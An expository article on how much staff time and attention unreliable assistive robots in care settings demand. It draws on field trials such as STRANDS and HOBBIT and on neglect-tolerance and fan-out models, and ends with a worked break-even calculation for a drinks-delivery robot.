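# The supervision burden of unreliable assistive robots

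## Assistive robots and the people who supervise them

Assistive robots help people who need care, teaching or therapy, or the people who provide it. They carry drinks to hospital rooms, lead children through rehabilitation exercises, and let relatives abroad look in on a parent in a dementia ward. They also get stuck, lose their Wi-Fi connection and run out of charge. Someone then has to notice and fix the problem, and in a care home or classroom that person usually has other people to look after. A robot's supervision burden is the time and attention people spend watching it, responding to it and recovering from its failures.

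The burden matters because saving carers' time is one of the main reasons for having the robot. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that robots could take over routine care and leave care workers free for the emotionally fulfilling parts. *Technology in care systems*, an article on how technology affects care jobs, compares that hope with the field studies and concludes that "machine babysitter" describes the care worker's new role rather well.

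### Kinds of robot

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) groups robots by the kind of help they give. Social robots help through company and conversation. One is PARO, a robotic seal for people with dementia, which can reduce agitation and improve mood if staff use it in scheduled sessions rather than just leaving it in the common room.

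Physical robots help people move, eat, wash or hold things. *User Acceptance of a Home Robotic Assistant for Individuals With Physical Disabilities* describes one that fetched a bottle of water from the fridge. It held the bottle still until a participant with paralysis had a grip on it, then let go when the participant said "thank you".

Service robots fetch and carry items. In *Nurses' Evaluation of a Service Robot for Inpatient Care*, Friese, Klebbe and Heimann-Steinert (2026) tested a German prototype that is 175 cm tall, weighs 133 kg and holds twelve half-litre bottles in its back. A nurse picks the rooms in a phone app and loads the bottles, and the robot then drives there at up to 1.4 km/h.

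Telepresence robots let people visit from a distance. *Working with a robot in hospital and long-term care homes* (Ren, Wong and colleagues, 2024) follows one such robot, the Double, in four Canadian care homes and a hospital. The Double is a screen on wheels that relatives drive from a laptop or phone, and the resident doesn't have to do anything.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues use "assistive robot" only for machines that help with physical tasks. The wider sense suits a discussion of supervision better, since the category probably makes little difference to a nurse who has to rescue a stuck robot.

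### The people around the robot

The person served is the pupil, patient or resident the robot is meant to help. That person often has trouble reporting a failure. Ren and colleagues cite a figure of 70% for the share of Canadian long-term care residents who have dementia. Nursing staff disagree about whether the person served should be in charge of the robot. According to the review *Nursing Staff's Perspectives of Care Robots for Assisted Living Facilities*, staff in two studies wanted the final say, mainly for safety reasons, while staff in others worried about how that would affect residents' autonomy.

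Carers are people who give care, paid or unpaid, such as nurses, care workers and relatives. In a classroom, the teacher has the same role. In private homes, where there is hardly any technical support, relatives often have to install and troubleshoot the robots.

A facilitator is a person on site who runs the robot during a session. In the scoping review *Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, 27 of 69 studies relied on researchers, nursing staff or relatives to facilitate. When a nurse facilitates, the ward's other patients still need care.

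A remote operator watches or controls the robot over a network. *Attune* (2026), a paper on how such operators spread their attention, describes work that ranges from driving the robot directly to monitoring one that mostly runs on its own. Some operators watch camera feeds for long stretches, and others wait for alerts. A daughter steering a Double round her father's room is also a remote operator, but she can't plug it in. At one of the homes that Ren and colleagues studied, relatives had trouble driving the robot back to its dock, so it had no power for the next visit and staff had to step in.

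The engineer builds, maintains or repairs the robot and usually works off site for the supplier. A supervisor at the same home wanted a central number to call, so that staff would not have to wait for one of the robot's main users to find out what was wrong.

### A robot that brings drinks

A care worker might look after six residents with a robot that makes 40 drink deliveries in an eight-hour shift. The care worker fills the cups and loads them onto the robot, which drives to each resident, offers the drink and comes back.

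The home is invented, but its details are realistic. Two of the homes in Ren and colleagues' study had one staff member for every six residents during the day. In the nursing home in Lleida, Spain, studied in *Systematic Hydration Rounds Versus a Socially Assistive Robot to Promote Fluid Intake* (Vallès-Carvajal, Selva-Pareja and colleagues, 2026), care workers took drinks round six times a day, from breakfast at nine to dinner at eight. Robots that carry drinks also exist. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* lists Care-O-bot 4, which served snacks and drinks to long-term care residents in field tests, and *The SMOOTH-Robot* describes a robot with a tray that holds up to 30 cups. The pandemic kept SMOOTH's developers out of care homes, so they tested it on people having lunch at a university. Forty deliveries is a little high for six people, but it gives the robot many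 chances to help and to fail.

### What counts as supervision

A failure is any event in which the robot does not do what its task required, whether or not anything is broken. Researchers who study how people cope with robot failures tend to use similarly broad definitions. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, count any departure from "ideal, normal, or correct functionality", including intentional behaviour that strikes people as wrong. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset of medical robot failures, separates the developer's view of failure from the user's, since a person can experience a failure while the hardware and software are working correctly.

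The German bottle carrier shows why the wide definition is right for care. When it meets an obstacle it can't get round, it stops and waits for the path to clear. This is safe, but if the obstacle is a parked wheelchair and nobody moves it, a resident goes without a drink, and for that resident the delivery has failed.

A silent failure is one the robot doesn't report, so a person must notice it. For example, infrared sensors under the cups on SMOOTH's tray detect when someone takes a cup, but not when a resident puts it down out of reach and forgets about it.

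An intervention is an action by a person to correct, restart, move or take over from the robot. It can be as small as pressing a button or as strenuous as carrying the robot. Two employees at one Canadian home found the 7.3 kg Double too heavy to carry, and the 133 kg robot is too heavy to lift by hand.

Monitoring means checking on the robot while it works, in case it fails, for example by glancing down the corridor or listening for its wheels. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), most participants decided when to step in by watching the robot. Novices waited for obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experienced operators gave it more time and stepped in when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. Glances are harder to count afterwards than interventions, so it is easy to underestimate this part of the burden.

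Supervision burden includes all of this, as well as the attention a robot requires when nothing has gone wrong. In Lleida, the robot approached the care workers after each drinks reminder, opened the intake record on its screen, and did not return to its charging base until they had filled it in. They would have had to fill in a paper record too, but having a robot wait for it was new. In discussing earlier work on user burden, *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) points out that the timing of such demands matters as well as their number. A call for help is a nuisance when a care worker is between two rooms, and much worse when they are helping someone with a swallowing problem to drink.

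Supervision burden is narrower than workload, which is everything the carer has to do in a shift. A robot can lower the workload and still impose a heavy supervision burden if it takes over a lot of work but needs a fair amount of watching. Even on a quiet day, when the workload is light, the robot may get stuck nine times.

The supervision burden is also separate from set-up and cleaning. The ethnographer James Wright, who studied robots in Japanese elder care, listed eleven jobs they brought with them, including configuring, storing, cleaning, updating and, last, overseeing. Voinea and Wangmo (2025) quote the list in *Socially assistive robots and meaningful work*. Most of these jobs have to be done whether or not the robot ever fails, and a manager can put them on a rota. Hung, Case and colleagues (2026), in *Living with a robot at home*, found that staff didn't have to run each call on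 the Double, but did have to keep it charged and in the right place, work that often went unseen. Upkeep can be hard to distinguish from recovery. Plugging the robot in every evening is upkeep, but having to charge it just as a family is due to call, because the last visitor missed the dock, is recovery from a failure.

Staff also have to learn to use the robot. Those in the Canadian study had training sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, and those in Lleida had about an hour. The effort of learning should shrink with practice, but a robot that keeps getting stuck behind the linen trolley will do so however well trained the staff are. Care homes also have to keep training people, because shifts rotate and staff leave. One employee guessed that 80% of her colleagues didn't know how the Double worked. Poor training adds to the supervision burden, since someone who has never handled the robot will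 take longer to get it going again.

### The argument in five premises

The worry about supervision burden rests on an argument that goes like this:

1. Robots in real homes, wards and classrooms fail often enough to need help in ordinary use.
2. The person at hand must notice the failure and fix it.
3. Noticing costs attention even while the robot works.
4. That attention comes at the expense of the person served.
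5. So the robot helps only if it takes over more than it demands.

None of these is true by definition, and for some robots in some places one or other of them is probably false.

Giuliani, Tian and colleagues note in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (2026) that people often present robots as precise machines that collaborate seamlessly with humans, but that reality "diverges significantly". Honig and Oron-Gilad reported in 2018 that robots in the field often went only a few hours between failures. For premise 1 to be false, a robot would have to get through ordinary weeks without anyone's help, in corridors full of walkers, hoists and oxygen stands. It could still make mistakes if they affected no one or if it recovered by itself, for example by finding its way back after a wrong turn.

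Premise 2 would be false if the robot noticed and repaired its own failures, or if someone elsewhere did. Something close to this happened in Lleida. A member of the research team checked the robots daily, the supplier's technician handled technical faults, and anything that hadn't run properly was run again later, so residents eventually got every scheduled reminder. This spared the care workers a lot of work, but an ordinary home that buys the same robot doesn't get a researcher with it. Trials with this kind of support will tend to make robots look easier to live with than they are. Where a home pays for a remote operator or an on-call engineer, premise 2 is false for the carer, although someone else is still supervising the robot.

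Premise 3 would be wrong if carers could safely forget the robot until it alerted them. That would require a robot that detects every failure that matters, including the cup out of reach, and carers who trust that no alert means no failure. The nurses in Friese and colleagues' study came close to this. They did paperwork while the robot made its deliveries, then checked the app to see whether it had finished. But the study took place in a laboratory with two patient rooms and participants playing the patients, and it measured what the nurses thought of the robot, not how often they looked up from their paperwork. The caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) thought that robots would reduce some risks but introduce others that would need continuous human oversight.

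Wright's fieldwork strongly supports premise 4. He warned that "caring for robots risks displacing caring for people". Without his work, I would have expected this premise to vary the most between settings. For it to fail, the attention would have to come from somewhere harmless, such as a slack half-hour or a facilitator with no other duties, or the carer would have to be able to attend to robot and person together. *Adapting a General Purpose Social Robot for Paediatric Rehabilitation through In-situ Design* (2017) describes an attempt to let therapists do both. NAO, a small humanoid robot, led children through their exercises, and the therapist lifted it into place beside the child, which was quicker and less error-prone than letting it position itself. The designers picked such tasks to fit in with what therapists were already doing and keep their focus on the patient. The drinks robot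 doesn't allow this, because the care worker has to leave the room when it stops at the far end of the corridor.

Carers' accounts of their work support the conclusion, premise 5. *Designing for Caregiving* (2022), a study of senior living communities, lists the new duties a care robot would bring, such as assigning its tasks and troubleshooting, and argues that the robot must ease enough existing work to offset them. Cleaning, loading and training also count as new duties, though they aren't supervision.

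This premise can fail even if the other four hold. A robot may provide something that no carer would have provided. In Hung and colleagues' study, a resident's daughter drove the Double to the window so that the two of them could watch the sunset, and counting the staff minutes saved would miss most of the benefit. The benefit may also be something other than time, so ten minutes spent watching a lifting robot can be worthwhile if it spares a nurse's back.

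Evidence that robots relieve staff is compatible with the premise that unreliable robots burden the people who supervise them. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* reports on a study that used 2017 survey data from about 860 Japanese nursing homes. If its headline finding is right, the robots in those homes, on the whole, saved staff more work than they created. In that case, the care worker with six residents would save more work by not carrying 40 drinks than she would add by loading the robot, glancing down the corridor to check on it and going to restart it.

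## How often assistive robots fail, and how failure is measured

Few teams have run the weeks-long trials needed to test premise 1, that robots fail often enough in ordinary use to need help. Two European projects ran such trials in the mid-2010s. STRANDS kept mobile robots running in a Vienna care home and in the offices of a British security company, and HOBBIT lent a one-armed household robot to 18 older people who lived alone.

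### Kinds of failure

Technical failures are faults in the robot itself or in something it depends on, such as the Wi-Fi. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) lists software crashes, problems with USB drivers, power cables and the network, wheels that stuck on carpet, and motors that stopped responding to commands.

Interaction failures occur between the robot and a person, as when the robot mishears, gives the wrong reply or reacts to an unintended signal. Bajones (2023), in *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction*, reports that speech recognition failed most of the time for most HOBBIT users. They mainly used the touchscreen instead, but the robot often interpreted an arm reaching for the screen as the gesture for "come closer".

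The distinction affects who can fix the problem. Anyone who can speak clearly can repeat a misheard command, but the supplier may have to restore a lost network connection. The two failures can look the same to a user, though. When the Hobbit robot didn't react as expected, some users couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake or the robot had malfunctioned.

Either kind of failure can be reported or silent. When something pressed a STRANDS robot's bumper, a safety cut-off stopped the motors, and the robot asked on its screen and aloud for someone to push it clear. It repeated the request until it was free, so anyone within earshot could learn of the failure. Hobbit's calendar reminders sometimes silently failed to appear, and only a user who had remembered the appointment anyway would notice. Hobbit could also complete the procedure for learning a new object without storing it. The user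 would find out only on asking the robot to fetch the object, perhaps days later. Some robots can detect such failures themselves, but Hobbit had no way to tell its users about them.

### A slow robot and a wrong delivery

Whether a slow delivery by the drinks robot counts as a failure depends on whether the task has a deadline. A ten-minute delay doesn't matter if the care worker wants each resident to have a glass of water some time in the morning, but it does if the drink is for taking a tablet before lunch. *Habilis-β*, a robot control model from the company Tommoro Robotics, comes with a test that uses time limits. In the simulated part of *Habilis-β* (2026), the robot had 15 seconds for two of the tasks and 30 for the third, and every overrun counted as an intervention. A care home could set limits in the same way, but it would need a different limit for almost every kind of delivery.

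Even a robot that is within its limit may take some attention, because a care worker who sees it standing in the corridor can't tell whether it is waiting or stuck. Developers can have the same trouble. When Hawes and colleagues plotted what one of their robots did over several weeks, a gap could mean either that the robot was charging or that it had failed.

Suppose the robot takes Mrs Novak's tea to her neighbour. Its log will probably record a success, but by the definition used here it has failed, since the task was to bring Mrs Novak her tea. The failure is silent, and if the neighbour has trouble swallowing, it is more dangerous than no delivery. In the *Habilis-β* test, a robot that picked up the wrong number of objects had to notice and correct this before time ran out, or the attempt counted as an intervention. The rule is fair, but it depended on an observer who knew the right number.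 Nobody was there to correct Hobbit's logs. An entry for "pick up object" showed that the user had given the command and the robot had gone through the routine, but not whether it had grasped anything.

### The measures

Researchers use several measures of reliability, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Tasks completed, divided by tasks attempted | How many tasks there are in a day |
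| Mean time between interventions | Running time, divided by number of interventions | How long each intervention takes |
| Time to recover | Time from a failure until the robot is working again | How often failures happen |
| Total system lifetime | Time the robot stays available before it fails beyond recovery or needs unplanned expert help | Help from people on site |
| Autonomy percentage | Time spent on tasks, divided by the time the robot was allowed to work | Whether the tasks did anyone any good |

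The success rate is the most common measure and the easiest to misread. Over an eight-hour shift with 40 deliveries, a drinks robot that succeeds 95% of the time will fail twice on average, and one that succeeds 80% of the time will fail eight times. If every failure takes one intervention, the care worker has to help the better robot about every four hours and the worse one about every hour. If failures are independent, the better robot has only about a 13% chance (0.95^40) of completing a shift without failing. To do so half the time, it would need a success rate of just over 98%.

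A robot with a higher success rate can need more supervision if its failures take longer to fix. For example, a robot that completes 95% of its tasks might fail by losing track of where it is, so that someone has to wheel it back to its dock and restart it, which takes 20 minutes. A robot that completes 80% might just stop in front of chairs and need a one-minute push. Over a shift of 40 tasks, the first robot would take up 40 minutes of staff time and the second would take up eight.

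A task can also succeed after a good deal of trouble. *Connecting the person with dementia and family* describes a trial of a telepresence robot in which relatives attempted 29 calls and 26 took place, a success rate of 90%. The researchers also logged 11 calls with connection problems, ten that dropped out and ten with hardware problems. Some calls may appear in more than one category, but many of the successful ones clearly needed intervention.

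*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey about robots that handle objects, defines an intervention rate to go with the success rate. It is the share of a run's time steps in which the robot has stopped or is asking for help, averaged over all runs. The two figures belong together because a robot can raise its success rate by asking for help whenever it is unsure. The intervention rate will also go up if the developers lower the level of doubt at which the robot asks, even though the robot hasn't become any worse at the task.

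### STRANDS in Vienna

The STRANDS robots were commercial wheeled machines that could run for 12 hours on a charge and drive themselves back to the charging station. The team tested one in 2014 and again in 2015 at the Haus der Barmherzigkeit, a large care home in Vienna, where it guided visitors, showed the date and the menu on its screen, and helped with walking therapy.

In 2014 the team wanted a total system lifetime of 15 days, but the longest run lasted seven. The Vienna robot ran for just under 21 days over 18 runs, an average of little more than a day each. Most runs ended because the software crashed or froze. By 2015 the team had made the software more reliable, and the robot at the same care home ran for 27 days over five runs, the longest just over 15 days. The share of its permitted hours that the robot spent on tasks rose from 39% to 54%. A robot at the security company ran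 for 28 days.

The robot could have reached its total system lifetime of fifteen days even if staff had pushed it out of a corner every hour, because that measure restarts from zero only when the robot fails beyond recovery or needs help that someone on site couldn't easily give. Hawes and colleagues also counted recoveries. In the two 2015 trials, which added up to about 62 days, the robots recovered from 177 bumper stops, or nearly three a day, and each one needed a person to push the robot clear. The count combines the care home and the offices, so the rate in Vienna may have been higher or lower. It also leaves out other navigation failures, in which the robot tried waiting or reversing and called for help if that didn't work.

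Which robot looks better depends on which of these numbers is compared. The CoBots, four robots from another project, covered 1,006 km, against 116 km for STRANDS, but their 3,199 runs lasted only 23 minutes on average and they couldn't charge themselves. A care home would probably prefer the robot that lasts for days, but it would also want to know about the pushing.

### HOBBIT in 18 homes

The Hobbit robot could drive around the home, pick things up from the floor, give reminders, play games and call for help in an emergency. *User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial in which 18 people in Austria, Sweden and Greece each had a Hobbit for three weeks and used it as they liked, with no set tasks.

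The conditions favoured the robot. The team turned down homes with stairs, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets, and in the others it removed loose carpets and laid ramps over thresholds. Users could phone for help at any hour. Even so, Bajones recorded poor results over the 268 days on which the robots were in use. The pick-up function worked fully on 14 days, partly on 87 and not at all on 167. Reminders worked fully on 18 days, while sending the robot to a particular place worked fully on 183.

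Estimates of how often the pick-up function worked on the same robots in the same homes vary widely with the counting method. Counting only fully working days gives about 5%. Bajones counts a partly working day as half a working day and reports 20% to 23%. Vincze and colleagues write that the function worked without difficulty 18% of the time.

They also report that navigation succeeded over 98% of the time. This may be consistent with the robots reliably going where they were told on only two days in three, because a robot that makes 20 trips a day and succeeds on 98% of them will complete every trip on about two-thirds of days.

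The robots raised 555 emergency calls on their own, roughly two for every day of use, although no emergency occurred in any of the trials. Many came from the fall detector or from fitness exercises that the robots misclassified as calls for help.

In *What a Year of Trials with a Mobile Robot in User Homes*, Vincze and Bajones report that users found 98% success in navigation acceptable, but not a robot that missed objects half the time. Users accepted occasional failures as long as the robot reported them. The only person to stop the trial early did so after the robot had twice driven out of its docking station for no apparent reason. A count of interventions would barely reflect this, since nobody had to rescue the robot.

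### What researchers have measured since

STRANDS and HOBBIT support premise 1 fairly strongly for the robots of ten years ago, which were research prototypes. There have been fewer long trials since then than one might expect, and they tend to involve simpler robots. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* describes a small talking robot that one participant had by her bed, and reports frequent problems in the first month, including faulty firmware. The participant hugged the robot, and it eventually fell and broke its neck. She also unplugged the router now and then. The researchers attached the robot to the bedside table so that she couldn't pick it up, and they hid the router behind the television. The physical damage then stopped.

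The newest measurements come from robots that handle objects in laboratories and warehouse-like settings. Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions in words into movements. In February 2026 Tommoro Robotics had a humanoid robot pack objects from two bins into boxes on a moving conveyor belt continuously for an hour. With the best-performing model, the robot completed 124 packing cycles, a success rate of 82.7%, and needed an intervention every 137 seconds, or about 26 an hour. With a rival model that had ordinary training, it completed 19 cycles and needed help every 46 seconds.

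An operator watched throughout and clicked a button to reset the robot whenever it ran out of time or got into trouble. In a similar test, the Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL), a robot arm moved items from one container to another. According to *Introducing PhAIL*, the team ran four models hundreds of times each, and the person running the robot didn't know which model was in control. The team's April 2026 slides, *Nebius Build Berlin*, give the mean time between human assists as about four minutes. The best model worked at 5% of a person's speed.

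*Habilis-β* also shows why time between interventions isn't enough on its own to measure reliability. In simulation, the developers trained one version of the model to move faster whenever precision didn't matter. Its success rate rose slightly, from 76.8% to 78.5%, and it completed more than twice as many tasks an hour. But the time between interventions fell from 72 seconds to 39, because a robot that attempts more tasks per hour has more chances to fail.

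A care home's drinks robot with an 82.7% success rate would fail about seven times in 40 deliveries. Because those deliveries are spread over a whole shift, a care worker would have to help only about every 70 minutes, though seven times a shift is still a lot. Driving a tray down a corridor is also much easier than picking jumbled objects out of a bin, and Hobbit was already far better at driving than at grasping. These tests are therefore good evidence that robots with hands still need frequent help, but weaker evidence about robots that only carry things.

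### Why a laboratory score says little about a ward

Most laboratory tests return the objects and the robot to their starting positions before each attempt. On a ward, each task starts wherever the last one ended, perhaps with the robot parked at an angle, half the cups gone and a visitor's chair added. *Habilis-β* found that models with high success rates on single attempts could deteriorate quickly when they had to repeat a task without a break. Partly for this reason, it trained its own model on continuous recordings.

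Doorways and thresholds also cause trouble. Vincze and Bajones found doorways 70 cm wide, which left a 56 cm robot 7 cm of clearance on each side. Vincze and colleagues often found thresholds as high as 25 mm. Care homes usually have wider doors, but they also have hoists and walkers that move around all day.

One of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015 ended when a decorator switched the robot off. A laboratory test would be unlikely to include a decorator, or someone who wants to hug the robot. A laboratory also has an engineer nearby who can fix some failures in seconds. The same failures could put a robot on a night shift out of action until morning.

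Field trials have their own bias, which makes robots look better. They record fewer failures when people stop asking for things that don't work, or never get the chance to ask. Hobbit didn't store the objects users had taught it, so in 13 of the 18 homes nobody ever ran the command to fetch one.

### Measuring what carers notice

In their review of robots in aged care, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues argue that laboratory testing alone often misses what matters in daily use, such as how staff cope with constant alarms. They want researchers to use the same core measures in simulation, laboratory trials, pilots and long deployments. These include false alarms per resident per day, time to recover after a failure, and the change in carers' workload.

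False alarms here include mistaken alerts about a resident, like Hobbit's emergency calls. Counting them per resident per day makes their effect on staff easier to see. A daughter looking after one parent may tolerate two a day. If each of the care worker's six residents had a robot like Hobbit, she would get about 12 a day, and as far as she knew, any of them could be a real fall.

For long deployments, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also want a log of every missed docking and network drop. From maintenance records, a home could work out the average time between failures, the average repair time, and how often the supplier had to reset the robot remotely. They note that trials in people's homes currently have no standard way of reporting maintenance time, remote support or types of failure, which makes robots hard to compare.

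Staff workload is the measure most directly relevant to premise 1, but the robot can't log it. Someone would have to record how long the care worker spent getting the robot going again, and whether she noticed the problem herself or the robot reported it. Someone would also have to check for wrong deliveries and cups left out of reach, for instance by comparing the robot's log with the residents' drinks charts.

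## How much attention a robot takes, and when it saves time

To convert a robot's failure rate into a share of a care worker's shift, we need to know how long she can leave the robot alone and how long she then needs to get it working again. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, built a model from these two quantities. They had in mind people who steer robots remotely, for example to search for disaster victims, but the arithmetic applies to any machine that needs occasional attention.

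### Neglect time and interaction effort

Neglect time is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. In Olsen and Goodrich's example, a simple robot drives in the direction the user sets until it reaches a tree, then stops. Its neglect time is how long it takes to reach the tree, so neglect time is shorter where the trees are closer together. Neglect time therefore depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the robot. The drinks robot will have a longer neglect time in an empty corridor at night than at eleven in the morning, when many residents are out with their walkers.

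Somebody also has to decide what level is acceptable, and people don't always want a long neglect time. *Workflow Complexity for Collaborative Interactions* (2017), a paper on how to measure work shared with automated agents, points out that medical professionals may prefer a less independent agent.

Interaction effort is the time a person must spend on the robot to restore its performance. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into four parts: choosing which robot to deal with, finding out what is going on, deciding what the robot should do, and getting it to do that. A care worker with a single robot only has to choose between the robot and a resident. She will probably spend most of the time walking to the robot and working out why it has stopped, and the push that frees it may take seconds.

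With NT for neglect time and IE for interaction effort, the model has three formulas:

- Robot attention demand (RAD) = IE / (IE + NT)
- Free time (FT) = 1 − RAD
- Fan-out (FO) = 1 / RAD = (IE + NT) / IE

Robot attention demand is the share of a person's time that one robot takes up, and fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at once. In the original paper, Olsen and Goodrich use NT for "neglect tolerance", which they measure as neglect time. Much of the interaction effort (IE) is mental, so they sometimes use IE only as a relative score for comparing interfaces, but working out the time in a shift requires IE in minutes.

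Suppose the drinks robot takes six minutes per delivery and the care worker needs eight minutes to deal with each failure. At a 95% success rate, it fails once every 20 deliveries on average, so it runs for 120 minutes between failures. If she can ignore it throughout, its attention demand is 8 / (8 + 120), or about 6%, her free time is 94%, and the fan-out is 16. At an 80% success rate, the robot runs for only 30 minutes between failures, so its attention demand rises to 21% and the fan-out falls to just under five.

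Olsen and Goodrich treat fan-out as a theoretical limit, so a figure of 16 doesn't mean that she could run 16 drinks robots. There may not be enough work for that many, and each extra robot makes it harder to choose between them and to remember what each was doing. In a care home, free time is the more useful figure, because six residents need the rest of her attention.

A robot that works longer on its own can also take longer to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its instructions as statements in formal logic. It might run for a long time on its own, but writing the instructions could take so long that the user would be worse off.

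### Watching a robot that is working

The example above assumes that the care worker never looks at the robot while it is running properly. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, found that users do watch working robots. They first measured neglect time by putting a simulated robot at a random spot in a maze, giving it a random goal, and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were consistently longer than the time users actually left robots alone. Videos showed that users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming. Users also set nearby goals because they didn't trust the robots to get round small obstacles.

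A robot can be active while someone watches it, and neglect time doesn't count that activity. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. They relate the two measures as AT = O × IT + NT, where AT is activity time, NT is neglect time, IT is interaction time, and O is the share of interaction time during which the robot is also working. Fan-out becomes AT / IT. For someone driving a car, O is 1 and NT is close to zero, so fan-out is about one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has an O of 0 and a very large fan-out.

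Interaction time in this version includes monitoring. If the care worker watches the 95% robot for a quarter of its running time, its activity time is still 120 minutes but its neglect time falls to 90 minutes. She spends 30 minutes watching it and eight dealing with the failure, so the attention demand is 30% instead of 6%. If she watches the 80% robot for half its running time, the attention demand rises from 21% to 61%.

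Olsen and Wood tested the fan-out equation in races with cash prizes, because some of their earlier paid volunteers hadn't tried very hard. Eight people each had 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in a maze. Average fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at any obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 for robots that planned a way around them. All three types had the same controls, so the interaction effort calculated from the equation should have been about the same for each, and it was. But the simulated robots never crashed or broke down, and Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less.

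Later researchers have kept trying to separate the robot's capability from the person's behavior. *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (2023) adds indirect interaction time, the extra attention someone gives a robot they don't trust. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because neglect time combines the robot's capability with how the person allocates attention. Perkins's model separates the two, and in three experiments it predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older models.

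Whether to count watching matters just as much in robot training. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) divides the seconds an operator spent intervening by the time the robot ran on its own. On four object-handling tasks, this comes to between 1% and 3% for one robot, so ten robots would take up 8.5% to 31% of an operator's time. *Zetta-RSR* (2026) counts the whole session as operator time, including stretches with no intervention, so one operator supervising four robots comes to a quarter of a person per robot. The tasks differed, but most of the gap probably comes from how the time was counted. The first method is more accurate for a care worker who can walk away from the robot, and the second for one who has to stay within sight of it.

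### Measuring neglect with a second task

Free time is hard to observe because someone sitting still may be daydreaming or thinking about the robot. Olsen and Goodrich suggested giving people a second task and seeing how much of it they got done. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used second tasks to control how long people neglected a robot. They defined neglect tolerance as neglect time and interaction time taken together.

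Forty students steered simulated robots through mazes. Each student worked with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The software then kept them away from that robot for a set time, from 5 to 60 seconds, while they steered a second robot or did two-digit sums. The researchers recorded how quickly each robot approached its goal, as a share of its top speed.

Some students drove the robot with a joystick, some told it what to do at the next junction, and some set a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, the waypoint robots were still working at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero. Joystick robots recovered fastest once the student returned, but they needed almost constant attention.

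Eight students then used a real robot in a condemned building, with Tetris as the second task. The robot again tolerated neglect better with waypoints, but it performed better when students directed it junction by junction. Its position estimate was imprecise, so the waypoints on the map didn't always match the right places on the floor. Choosing between the two methods means deciding how much robot performance to give up to save the person's time.

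Crandall and colleagues also used results from people running one or two robots to predict how long 24 other people would need to complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less independent robots, people finished sooner than predicted because they changed tactics, spreading the robots out and ignoring any that had no target nearby.

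*Plan or not* (2014) used a simulated search and rescue, with puzzles as the user's second task. It reports a fan-out of 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. Dividing one by the fan-out gives the share of the user's attention each robot took, about 43% and 60%. Even the robot that could plan left the user little more than half their time, which most carers would find difficult.

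### What false alarms add

The original model leaves out the time taken up by a robot that calls for help when nothing is wrong. Elara's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions*, adds two measures to the model, false alarm time and false alarm demand, and redefines fan-out to match. Elara, Wijesoma and colleagues (2010), in *False Alarm Metrics for Human-Robot Interactions in Service Robots*, use "false alarm" for erroneous interactions between a person and a robot, which they link to accidents. This meaning, in both works, is wider than a report of a failure that did not happen.

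A simple version of the idea adds the time spent on false alarms to interaction effort. Suppose the 95% drinks robot raises three false alarms for every real failure, and the care worker needs two minutes to check each. She then spends 14 minutes instead of eight on the robot for every 120 minutes it runs. Its attention demand rises from 6% to 10% and its fan-out falls from 16 to under ten, even though it delivers drinks just as well as before.

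Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) tested their extended model on a service robot, Robo-Erectus@Home, in *Experimenting Extended Neglect Tolerance Model for Human Robot Interactions in Service Missions*. An operator used the robot for a walking-assistance task, both by remote control and in a semi-autonomous mode. The measured false alarm demand and performance largely agreed with the predictions in both modes, and the extended model estimated them better than the old one. That study set the lowest acceptable performance at half the robot's peak. Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011), in *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, raised that threshold to 80% and got much the same result.

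These tests are modest because the model's developers ran them, on a single robot, and because any model that includes errors should do better than one that leaves them out. The operator's job was to control the robot, whereas a care worker would also have to leave a resident to check each alarm.

### The break-even condition

Attention demand compares a robot's needs with its own running time. A care home would rather know whether the robot gives back more time than it takes, which is premise 5 of the argument about supervision burden. It does if:

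time saved > monitoring + recovery + fixed overhead

Suppose each of the 40 deliveries in a shift saves the care worker three minutes and takes the robot six. Each failure takes her eight minutes to deal with, including delivering the drink herself if necessary. Fixed overhead, such as loading, cleaning and charging, takes 20 minutes a shift. A home could replace these assumed figures with its own.

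| Minutes per shift | 95% success, watched a quarter of the time | 80% success, watched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 120 | 120 |
| Monitoring | 60 | 120 |
| Recovery | 16 | 64 |
| Fixed overhead | 20 | 20 |
| Net saving | 24 | −84 |

The better robot saves the care worker 24 minutes a shift, while the worse one adds 84 minutes of work. Monitoring takes the most time with both robots. It accounts for 60 minutes of the 108-minute difference between them, and recovery accounts for the other 48. With the 95% robot, monitoring takes longer than recovery once the care worker watches for more than 16 minutes a shift, or about 7% of the running time.

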